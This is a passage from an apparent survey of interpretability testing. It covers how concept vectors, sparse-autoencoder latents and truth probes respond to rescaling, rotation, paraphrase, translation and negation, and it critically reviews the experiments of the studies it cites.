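*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) fills the image by repeating the patch instead of enlarging it, so every feature keeps its original size. For an image of 210 × 210 pixels, SPACE can cut out squares of 35 × 35 pixels, keep those that an attribution map marks as most important, and tile each one in a 6 × 6 grid. SPACE prepares the random patches used for comparison in the same way, whereas ACE compares enlarged patches with whole images.

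In one test, a network detected cracks in concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Each of two runs of SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with the maximum importance of 1. In three runs of ACE, 80% of the concepts showed ordinary concrete, and no concept scored above 0.61. Most of the concepts that showed cracks scored close to 0, which is almost certainly wrong because cracks are the only notable feature in these images.

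The comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling, because SPACE also selects and groups patches differently. Running SPACE with enlarged patches instead of tiled ones would isolate it. Tiling also has drawbacks, since it creates seams, shows the network 36 copies of one crack and cuts up any feature larger than a tile. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that seams rarely matter in quality control, where defects are usually small and local.

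### When the training objective ignores scale

A symmetry can also warn a tester that a concept may be missing from a layer, before anyone fits a probe. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, give an example from ultrasound videos of the heart. Doctors use these videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

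EF = (V_full − V_empty) / V_full,

where V_full and V_empty are the ventricle's largest and smallest volumes. Volumes of 120 and 48 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 60%, and so do volumes of 2 and 0.8 millilitres. Multiplying both volumes by the same positive number never changes the result.

Han and Kim built a concept bottleneck, a network that has to calculate its answer from a few named quantities, in this case the two volumes. They first trained it only to predict the ejection fraction. The training error depends only on the ratio of the volumes, so it is the same for every pair in the orbit (λV_full, λV_empty), even if λ differs from patient to patient.

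On 1,276 test videos, the average error in ejection fraction was 6.89 percentage points, about as good as the 7.13 points for a network without the bottleneck. But every prediction of the larger volume lay between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, while the true volumes averaged 91.6 millilitres with a standard deviation of 45.7. Predictions of the smaller volume still correlated with the true values at 0.63, so checking only that correlation could have missed the failure.

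The symmetry allowed this outcome but did not make it inevitable, because the correct volumes would have given an equally low training error. The symmetry also explains why Han and Kim's first attempted fix failed. They added a penalty for errors in the ratio V_empty/V_full, but that ratio equals 1 − EF, so the penalty repeated the original objective.

Penalising errors in millilitres reduced the average error from 43.0 to 16.0 millilitres for the smaller volume and from 89.8 to 25.8 for the larger one, while the error in ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points. The predicted volumes still varied only about half as much as the true ones. Han and Kim suspect this is because shrinking every video to the same grid removes information about the physical size of a pixel. Pixel size ranged from 0.011 to 0.061 centimetres in a separate set of recordings. The results come from one dataset, with two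 or three training runs per setting.

InceptionV3 did not need object size for its final answer either, but its middle layers still encoded it. Those layers have hundreds of channels and can carry information that is irrelevant to the objective, while Han and Kim's layer could hold only two numbers. A symmetry of the objective is therefore a good reason to check a concept in absolute units, but a tester still has to measure what a particular layer contains.

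### Few tests with rotation

Few studies have tested concept vectors by rotating images. In *Interpretable CNN Pruning for Preserving Scale-Covariant Features in Medical Imaging* (2020), Graziani, Lompech and colleagues suggested extending their analysis of size to rotation, but most later work has instead studied image embeddings, the activation vectors that an encoder produces. In 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the robustness of concept vectors with mirroring, greyscale, noise and new backgrounds, but not rotation.

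*What DINO saw* (2026) reports the closest recent test, on DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. A linear probe labelled each part of a photograph with the object it showed, so the probe in effect had one concept vector per kind of object. The researchers rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, computed the activations, rotated the grid of activations back and applied the probe. If the encoder were equivariant in this sense, the labels would have been as accurate as those for the unrotated photograph.

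Each label's score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The score fell from 0.762 for upright photographs to 0.456 after a quarter turn and 0.476 after a top-to-bottom flip. A shift that wrapped around the edges barely changed the score (0.760). The large drops after rotation and flipping do not show whether the encoder or the probe is at fault. If a probe refitted on rotated photographs did well, the encoder would still contain the information, but in directions that the first probe had not learned to use.

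In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) fitted linear maps between the embeddings of original and transformed images, much as Lenc and Vedaldi did for single layers. R² was about 0.79 for a shift and 0.32 for a three-dimensional rotation of an object. They attribute the lower figure to a limit on how many sequential steps a fixed-depth network can perform. That could explain errors over long chains of rotations, but not a poor fit for a single rotation. A simpler explanation is that rotating an object reveals a side the first image does not show.

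Other studies train a probe to identify the transformation itself. In *Substance or Style*, the full version of *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) trained probes to tell which of 30 transformations, including a rotation of between 90° and 270°, had been applied to an image, or whether it was unchanged. Small nonlinear probes were right in 93–98% of cases, depending on the encoder. A single hidden layer could also predict both the transformation and the object's class about as accurately as layers trained for one task.

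A probe can succeed at this task even when the embedding is not equivariant, although Rashtchian and colleagues call the task a direct measure of equivariance. For example, one number in the embedding could record whether the image is upright while every other number changes unpredictably. A probe would then identify the rotation perfectly, but no rule could predict the new embedding from the old one. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) avoids this problem by testing separately whether a probe can predict a transformation's settings and whether it can predict the transformed embedding.

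Similarity between embeddings can also mislead. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated written characters by up to 90° and found that the embeddings from four encoders became less similar to the originals. DINOv2's embeddings changed most, while those from the encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed relatively little. Yet when asked whether rotating one character would give another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 2% of the true matches among handwritten characters from 50 scripts. An embedding that hardly changes may keep the character's identity but lose the angle, and the later parts of the model may also fail to use what the embedding contains.

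The design of a rotation probe can impose a symmetry. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) uses a linear probe to estimate an object's rotation between two images from |f₁ − f₂|, the absolute difference between their embeddings. Swapping the images reverses the direction of rotation but leaves this difference unchanged. The probe can therefore estimate the size of the rotation, which is all the study uses it for, but not its direction, even if both embeddings recorded it perfectly.

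## Tests of sparse autoencoders with rotation and rewording

A tester can work out how a concept vector's score should respond to a rotation because the concept is named. The thousands of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no names, so a tester can't work out their correct responses in the same way. Even a perfect SAE can activate different latents for an image and its rotated copy, so a mismatch does not show that the SAE is flawed.

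Suppose a layer has two activations that record which way an arrow points: (0, 1) for up, (1, 0) for right, (0, −1) for down and (−1, 0) for left. An SAE can reconstruct these with four latents, one for each direction. Its code for an upward arrow is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a clockwise quarter turn changes the code to (0, 1, 0, 0). The two codes share no active latent, although the layer is exactly equivariant and the reconstruction is perfect. If the SAE instead used one latent for "arrow" and another for its direction, the codes would share the "arrow" latent, but every arrow would need two active latents, and SAE training favours fewer. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) notes that the sparsest code therefore has one latent per transformation for every feature that depends on orientation.

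The right prediction is that the latents swap activations in an orderly way. If h(x) = Dz(x) and the layer obeys h(gx) = M_g h(x), then

h(gx) = M_g D z(x).

If M_g also maps each dictionary direction to a direction in the dictionary, then M_g D = DP, where P only reorders the latents, and Pz(x) is a valid code for the rotated image. The latents then fall into families. Under quarter turns, an arrow has a family of four latents, a straight line has two because a half turn leaves it unchanged, and a circle has one. Rotating the image reorders the activations within each family, so their sum or maximum should not change.

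### Finding the families

To look for families of latents in an ordinary SAE, a tester can record each latent's activation on every rotated version of many images. A latent's partner has the same pattern of activations one quarter turn later. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes a test of this kind but gives no results for it.

With thousands of latents to choose from, some will match by chance, so the tester should pick partners on one set of images and measure the match on another. Following the partners through four quarter turns should also lead back to the original latent. A missing partner does not prove that the SAE is faulty. If its curve latents are tuned to curves at 0°, 50° and 100°, a quarter turn moves a 0° curve to 90°, which falls between two latents.

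Gorton instead built the symmetry into the dictionary, using a method called a group crosscoder. She applied it to the fifth layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 whose early layers researchers have studied closely. For each photograph she made 32 versions, with 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and a mirrored copy of each. She then chose a point in the original, found the matching point in every version, and joined the 32 lists of activations into one long vector. The crosscoder receives only the activations for the original photograph and has to predict the whole vector:

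z = ReLU(W h(x) + b), (h(g₁x), …, h(g₃₂x)) ≈ Dz + c.

Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, which record how the layer responds to one feature as the image turns.

Comparing the blocks within an entry reveals the feature's symmetry. For a curve, the blocks matched only after a full turn. For a straight line, they also matched half a turn apart, as expected, because a line looks the same after half a turn. The method used no information about which entries were lines. The result also fits earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues, who found neurons in this network that respond to the same kind of curve at different orientations.

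Gorton compared pairs of entries by shifting the blocks of one until it best matched the other. On a map based on this similarity, the entries formed clusters that largely agreed with families researchers had already proposed for the layer. A similar map for an ordinary SAE looked less distinct. However, that map used plain cosine similarity, which does not account for matches after a rotation, so the comparison does not show how much the crosscoder itself helped. The evidence is also visual, comes from one layer, and does not include a count of how many latents belong to a complete family.

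### One matrix for every quarter turn

Erdogan and Lucic measured the layer before they trained an SAE on it. They used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, that compress and reconstruct synthetic images. Each image had four shapes, one per quadrant, drawn from a set of eight. For p quarter turns, they fitted a single matrix M so that

h(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖ h(x).

The matrix M predicted the middle layer's 256 activations on the transformed input with an average R² of 0.987. Using the original activations as the prediction gave only 0.05 for the convolutional network and 0.49 for the other network. The layers were therefore far from invariant but almost perfectly equivariant, so a tester can state what an SAE should do. The tester could check whether the latents form families by multiplying each dictionary direction by M and finding the dictionary direction closest to the result.

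Erdogan and Lucic used M to avoid needing families. Their SAE receives the activations for an image at any orientation and reconstructs the activations for the same image in its standard orientation. Multiplying by Mᵖ then restores the rotation. Because the latents do not have to record orientation, the dictionary has 2,048 of them, compared with 8,192 in an ordinary SAE with room for all four orientations.

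To compare the SAEs, the researchers trained probes on 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. Some asked only whether a shape was present, and others asked about its position, its orientation or both. For presence, the new SAE's latents gave the best results of any SAE. They did worse on position and orientation, as they should, since they are meant to ignore rotation. When the probes instead used the reconstructions, with the rotation restored, the new SAE outperformed the ordinary ones on every group of questions.

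Some of this gain may come from the new SAE's two-layer encoder, because an ordinary SAE with the same encoder matched it when 32 latents could be active. The new SAE generally reconstructed the activations less well at a given sparsity. The experiment covers only quarter turns of simple images whose standard orientation the researchers knew, so it does not show whether one matrix would work as well in a large network. A rotation test could not validate these latents, because training had already forced them to ignore rotation.

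### Latents that drop out under paraphrase

Rewording has no counterpart to M, because paraphrases do not form a group and no fixed rule maps every sentence's activations to those of its paraphrase. The tester has to decide what each latent should do. If "the doctor phoned at noon" becomes "the physician called at midday", a latent for medical workers should stay active, while a latent for the word "doctor" should switch off. An SAE with exactly the same active latents for both sentences would have lost the difference in wording.

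Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) proposed feature sensitivity, a measure of whether a latent that is active on one text is also active on similar texts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, applied it to paraphrases. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero, on the eighth layer of the small language model GPT-2. They had GPT-4o write two paraphrases of each of 150 texts and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

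Latents active on at least half of inputs nearly always survived. Rare latents, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, often did not, and their sensitivity fell as k rose. The last column gives the share of texts for which the lowest kept score was less than 0.01 above the highest rejected score.

| Latents kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
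| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size had little effect on sensitivity, which was 0.575 with 3,072 latents and 0.570 with 12,288. Reconstruction improved as k rose, but choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would have meant choosing the least stable one.

Huang and colleagues traced the losses to the cutoff. One sentence said that the band BIGBANG "transcends language", and its paraphrase said that the band "surpasses language barriers". A latent that ranked 128th for the original, just inside the cutoff, ranked 155th for the paraphrase and dropped out. Among the eighth of latents closest above the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest above it. The closest group's average rank fell from 120 to 156.

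These rates overstate the loss of active latents. A TopK SAE also sets negative scores to zero, and with k = 128 the lowest-scoring latents it keeps often have negative scores. The eight groups contain 37,756 latents, or almost 128 for each of 295 text pairs, so they appear to include some that were never active. Latents can also drop out without competing for places. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that gives each latent its own threshold, 61.8% of the active latents nearest their thresholds switched off under paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

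Sensitivity also needs a baseline, because a latent that is active on every text scores a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues found that rare latents, those active on at most 5% of inputs, stayed active on 69.0% of true paraphrases but were also active on 45.2% of paraphrases of unrelated texts. The second figure is surprisingly high, probably because the SAE was trained on the activations of single tokens but tested on averages over all the tokens in a text. These averages may resemble each other more than single-token activations do.

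### Added context, formats and adjectives

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 SAEs from eight language models on 1,000 prompts. They altered each prompt in six ways, with 15 versions of each, and compared the active latents at the last token of a phrase that every version contained. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

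They also fitted linear classifiers on SAE latents to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, then counted how often each kind of change altered the classification. The examples in the table are changes to the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

| Change | Example | Overlap | Verdicts changed, Gemma 3 4B | Verdicts changed, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
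| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

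On average, added context and wrappers changed far more latents than local edits did. The changes were also systematic. For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that had moved strongly and in a consistent direction. In all 27 SAEs, these latents moved more on average with added context and wrappers than with local edits. On new versions of the prompt, the selected latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents drawn at random from the same candidate pool.

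Resetting about 20 such latents to their original values corrected 72% of the classifiers' errors on altered prompts. The reset changed only the classifiers' input, so it does not show that the language model itself would have behaved differently. The number of latents that change is also a poor predictor of how many verdicts change. In Llama, punctuation changes altered slightly more verdicts than format wrappers did, although they left many more latents unchanged.

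Added context is not strictly a symmetry, because the text keeps the original request but also mentions an office window, and a latent that tracks the earlier topic may correctly respond to that. "Restate and answer" asks the model to do something extra. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets, yet this kind of edit left the most latents in place. A tester who treated the wrappers as symmetries and the new name as a change in meaning would expect the wrappers to preserve more latents, and would find the opposite. Overlap at one token seems to depend more on how much of the surrounding text has changed than on whether the facts have.

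Adding adjectives allows a more precise prediction, that latents for the noun should stay active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel." They checked which of the latents active on the noun without adjectives were still active on the noun with them. Typically 20–60% had switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Some of this switching off may be correct, because a latent for "noun straight after *a*" should switch off when an adjective comes between them, but the higher figures are hard to explain this way.

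In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had scores close to zero, rather than strongly negative, in the layer where they disappeared. The information may therefore have faded from that position after the model used it. TopK SAEs cannot meet the prediction when all k places are already taken, because each new latent for "yellow" must displace another.

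A latent that stays active may still affect the model's output differently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many different prompts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. In three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had one consistent effect. Latents linked to a city's country had more orderly effects than latents involved in copying words from the prompt, which makes sense because the word to be copied varies. A latent's effects might be more consistent across paraphrases of a single prompt.

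Ordinary rewordings may also miss the worst cases. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) showing that tiny adversarial changes to the input can manipulate the concepts read from an SAE. An attacker searches for such changes, so an average over ordinary paraphrases is a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do.

### Whether the model or the SAE changed

When a paraphrase changes the active latents, either the model's activations changed substantially or the SAE magnified a small difference. Comparing the raw activations with the SAE codes for the same pair of texts can distinguish these cases.

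Suppose an SAE has three latents with perpendicular directions and keeps only the two highest scores. The activations are (5, 2.1, 2.0) for a sentence and (5, 2.0, 2.1) for its paraphrase. Their cosine similarity is 0.9997, so the model represents the sentences almost identically. The codes are (5, 2.1, 0) and (5, 0, 2.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.85 and share only one active latent, so the SAE caused nearly all of the change between them.

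The tester needs a common scale, since a cosine similarity of 0.9 may be high for codes but low for raw activations. One option is to divide the average distance between paraphrases by the average distance between unrelated texts, separately for the activations and the codes. Bouchacourt and colleagues did something similar with images.

| Raw activations | SAE code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
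| Stable | Stable | Neither responds much to the rewording |
| Stable | Changed | The SAE magnified a small difference |
| Changed | Changed | The model responded, and the SAE may have added to it |
| Changed | Stable | The SAE left out the part that changed |

To separate the two contributions in the third row, the tester can add random shifts to the original activations, each the same length as the shift that the paraphrase caused. If the random shifts switch off as many latents as the paraphrase did, the SAE is fragile in general, and the dropouts are little evidence of how the model handles paraphrases.

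Huang and colleagues did not compare raw activations, but they used the same model and texts when they raised k from 32 to 128. The sensitivity of rare latents fell by 14.8 percentage points, and that difference must come from the SAE. However, different latents can count as rare at each k, so the same latents may not have become less stable. Even at k = 32, more than a third of rare latents dropped out, which either the model or the SAE could have caused.

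Mei and Ma instead intervened on Pythia, a small language model, by stopping later tokens from attending to the added context. The response of the selected latents fell to 5.5% of its original size for irrelevant context and 9.6% for distracting context. In this case, the latents' response mostly reflected a real change in the model, and penalizing the SAE for it would have been a mistake.

Bolik and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity, using different words instead of paraphrases. They tested whether each measure placed typical members of a category, such as a robin among birds, closer to the category's name than unusual ones, such as a penguin. The overlap between active latents was almost unrelated to human ratings of typicality, but it agreed better with the cosine similarity of the raw activations. Much of the mismatch therefore came from the model, but the SAE added some,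 since grouping words by raw activations usually recovered the human categories slightly better than grouping them by latents.

### Features defined by invariance

Researchers can train latents to be stable under paraphrase. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for latents that fall below the cutoff when a text is reworded. On texts not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction. Survival on true paraphrases rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the baseline, activation on paraphrases of unrelated texts, rose almost as much, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the gain in survival therefore came from latents becoming more active in general. After correction for chance, survival rose from 0.43 to 0.50.

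Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, make invariance part of the definition of a feature. For each original sentence, they measure how far the activations move under paraphrases and under edits that change the meaning. They then look for directions v with a high value of

λ(v) = (vᵀS_changed v) / (vᵀS_same v),

where S_changed and S_same summarise the movements of each kind. If edits to the meaning produce an average squared movement of 4 along some direction and paraphrases produce 1, then λ = 4. A direction with 9 and 9 has more movement overall but scores only 1.

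The method fits these directions separately for each group of sentences, using ten paraphrases at a time. Ten paraphrases can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so the sample shows no variation along most directions. The method adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it could still pick a direction because those ten paraphrases happened not to vary along it.

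The researchers therefore tested the directions on ten other paraphrases from the same group. They swapped the invariant part of the activations between sentences and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved, using a divergence that is 0 for identical predictions. Across nine models, swaps between paraphrases gave 0.03–0.05, swaps with meaning-changing edits gave 0.34–0.43, and swaps with unrelated sentences gave 0.97–0.99. The low figure for paraphrases is partly due to the method, which chose directions along which paraphrases hardly differ, so swapping their values changes little. The effect of the other swaps is better evidence that the model uses these directions, since the selection did not guarantee this.

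Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, learn a shared dictionary of 256 directions for each model. Training rewards the directions for reconstructing the shift in activations that a change of meaning causes, using 32 of them at a time. It also penalises any response to a paraphrase. If A holds the directions and Δ is a shift in the activations, their score is

S/T = average of ‖AᵀΔ_changed‖² / ‖AᵀΔ_same‖²,

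with the denominator averaged over the paraphrases of each sentence. A score above 1 means that changes in meaning produce the larger response.

The learned directions scored between 1.05 and 2.05 across seven models. Without the penalty, using only sparse reconstruction, the scores fell to between 0.58 and 1.02. Random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Because random directions preserve relative distances fairly well, their scores imply that paraphrases moved the raw activations further than changes in meaning did. The directions learned from reconstruction alone mostly kept this imbalance.

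The imbalance may partly reflect the choice of paraphrases. The eight styles included turning a sentence into a question or a command, which changes what the speaker is doing with it. Ahtesham and Zhong also list a change of intent among the edits that alter meaning, so the two groups are not clearly separate. They read the activations at the last token, where replacing a full stop with a question mark could have a large effect.

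A paraphrase test cannot validate any of these features, because paraphrases were part of their training or selection. New paraphrases can still check for overfitting. When Ahtesham and Zhong left two styles out of training, the score on those styles stayed between 1.13 and 3.32, which is good evidence that the stability extends beyond the styles used in training. On unfamiliar topics, the score ranged from 0.96 to 1.76. But a direction could be stable under rewording and still mix several concepts or carry the wrong label. Ahtesham and Zhong also found that the new directions match a paraphrase to its original more often than an equally large standard set does (29–46% of the time, against 20–29%). Because paraphrases were part of the training, this result is a check on the training objective and not independent support for the features.

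Interventions come closer to an independent test. Ahtesham and Zhong took sentences with an altered meaning, removed the contribution of the 32 active directions, and measured how far the model's predictions moved back towards those for the original sentence. They typically moved 7–29% of the way, depending on the model, while removing inactive directions of the same size had almost no effect. That control is too weak, because the active directions reconstruct the difference between the two sentences, and any set that reconstructs it well should have a similar effect. Repeating the intervention with the directions trained only for reconstruction would show whether invariance adds anything.

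## Tests of truth probes with paraphrase, translation and negation

A measure of truth should not change when a statement is paraphrased, whereas nobody can say in advance how a paraphrase should affect an unnamed latent. Researchers train truth probes on a language model's activations for true and false statements, usually taken at the last token of each statement. Some hope to build lie detectors this way, because a model can confidently output a falsehood even when its activations distinguish that falsehood from the truth.

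Let s(x) be the probe's raw score for a statement x, so that σ(s(x)) is its estimate of the probability that x is true. A paraphrase or translation should get the same score as the original. Negation should turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.1, and since σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), the raw score should change sign:

s(paraphrase of x) = s(x) and s(negation of x) = −s(x).

Both predictions assume that the edit has its intended effect on the meaning.

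Most studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. An unchanged AUC is a weaker result than unchanged scores. Suppose true statements score 2, false ones score −2, and paraphrasing adds 3 to every score. The paraphrases score 5 and 1, so the AUC is still 1, but a probe that calls every statement with a positive score true would now call the false statements true as well. The tester should also compare the scores within each pair.

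### Fixed and retrained probes

A tester can check whether a probe transfers by training it on the original statements and applying it, unchanged, to reworded ones. Training a new probe on some of the reworded statements and testing it on the rest shows whether the model's activations still separate true statements from false ones. The two experiments can give opposite results on the same model.

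| | Retrained probe works | Retrained probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probe works** | The same direction separates true from false in both wordings | Probably a problem with training, since retraining could have found the fixed probe |
| **Fixed probe fails** | The activations still separate true from false, but the old probe misses it | This kind of probe finds no separation at this layer |

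Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the bottom-left outcome in *The Confidence Manifold*, although they changed the dataset and not just the wording. They trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On HaluEval, whose items also include a passage of text, these fixed probes had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47, depending on the model. Probes retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. Someone who saw only the fixed probes' results might have concluded that the models did not represent correctness on HaluEval.

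### Retraining on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining experiment on ten models from four families. They used a set of simple true and false statements and three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers. They altered the items by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation, changing the word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), translating them into French or Spanish, or negating them. For each version, they trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one. They also used P(True), asking the model whether a statement is correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies.

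For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original true-false statements. The AUC fell as the altered statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity:

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Rarer or stranger text has higher perplexity. The decline was not limited to facts the model had failed to learn, since it was about as steep for exam questions that the model answered correctly.

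The paper concludes that models' representations of truth depend on a superficial resemblance to their training data. Another possible explanation is that typos and stray punctuation damage the text. A typo can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", and punctuation every five characters splits words into fragments that the model may not recognise. Comparing the different alterations helps to separate these explanations. The table gives the results for the nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

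| Alteration | Damages the text? | Perplexity | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and stray punctuation | Yes | Rises | Falls |
| Unusual word order | No | Rises | Falls |
| Translation | Not if it is accurate | No measurable rise | Falls |
| Negation | No | No rise | Unchanged |

Neither damage nor perplexity can explain the whole decline, because unusual word order also lowered the AUC and translation had a larger effect than its perplexity would suggest. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, since it averages over tokens and a model may split French words into more tokens than English ones. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline when they replaced perplexity with a count of how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in one model's training data. This supports perplexity as a measure of familiarity but does not rule out damage, because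 damaged text is rare too. To separate damage from unfamiliarity, researchers could ask the model to restore each damaged statement, then analyse only those it restores correctly.

Haller and colleagues selected the best layer on the original statements and used it for every altered version, but they should have selected the layer again when retraining the probes. If a model needs extra layers to make sense of a misspelled name, the distinction between true and false could appear in a later layer than the one they probed.

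Comparisons between models also need care. The slope of AUC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. The paper describes these slopes as standardised, but a slope below −1 is impossible if both quantities are standardised. Damaging the text may raise perplexity less in a larger model, which would make the slope steeper for the same loss of AUC. On the exam questions, the slopes for both Gemma models were slightly positive, with wide margins of error, so the decline did not appear in every case.

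The results do not show that the probes were wrong, because the model's own answers also got worse. P(True) declined with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe.

### Fixed probes that disagree

Two studies from 2026 applied fixed probes to reworded text and got very different results. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions of each model apart. Cho, Wu and colleagues trained their probe on correct and incorrect answers within a single model, Qwen2-7B.

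| | Zolfaghari | Cho, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Two fine-tuned versions of a model | Correct and incorrect answers |
| Rewording | Synonyms, new sentence structure, or translation there and back | Prefixes such as "To be precise," |
| AUC, original wording | At least 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| AUC, reworded | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

The second study's rewording was extremely mild. Each answer appeared in five versions: the original and four that only added a short prefix. The probe reads the last token, and the words just before it were the same in every version. The result therefore shows that the probe tolerates an introductory phrase, which is much less than tolerating a paraphrase. However, the reported loss of 7.2% overstates the effect of rewording, because it compares the reworded answers with the probe's training data. Compared with the original wording of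 unseen answers, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

Zolfaghari's paraphrases were much stronger, but the collapse may have another cause. In four of the five models, the same kind of probe kept an AUC of at least 0.99 on exam questions from a different dataset. It would be odd if a direction still worked on a new subject but failed when words were replaced with synonyms. Replacing words also lowered the AUC about as much as restructuring whole sentences did (to 0.587 and 0.593, respectively, for Llama 3.1 8B).

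Zolfaghari warns that the paraphrase runs may have used adapters (the small sets of weights added in fine-tuning) with different settings from those in the main experiment. This could matter a great deal, because a probe could also distinguish two versions of a model fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1. Each fine-tuning run evidently changes the model in its own detectable way, so a direction fitted to one pair of adapters might fail on another pair even if the wording stayed the same. Applying the probe to the original wording of the same 106 questions, with the same adapters, would show whether paraphrasing lowered the AUC. If the AUC were still near 0.55, paraphrasing would not be the cause.

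A tester can also keep a statement fixed and change the text around it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before statements in four models. "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the probability of "the children are wet", while an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should not change it. They divided the unwanted change by the effect of the relevant premise, since otherwise a probe unaffected by any context would look ideal. If the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6, the error is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too.

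### Why negation is a harder test

A probe that gives every statement the same score cannot pass a negation test. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that two earlier kinds of truth probe failed this test. According to Schouten and colleagues' summary of those results, the probes did not generalise to negated statements even when the training data included some.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that failures on negated statements come more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the choice of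 probe made little difference. On statements about animals, a control with random weights gave AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1 for the trained model, so the distinction did not come from the probes themselves.

However, Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass on every topic and still be a poor detector. Their training data also don't determine the right answer. Each sentence below states or denies a basic claim about where Paris is.

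| Statement | Basic claim correct? | Contains "not"? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two rows, a statement is true exactly when its basic claim is correct. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore cannot learn whether to track the statement's truth or the correctness of its basic claim. If it tracks the basic claim, perhaps because the model strongly associates Paris with France, its AUC on negated statements will be 0. This failure could occur even if the model represents truth well.

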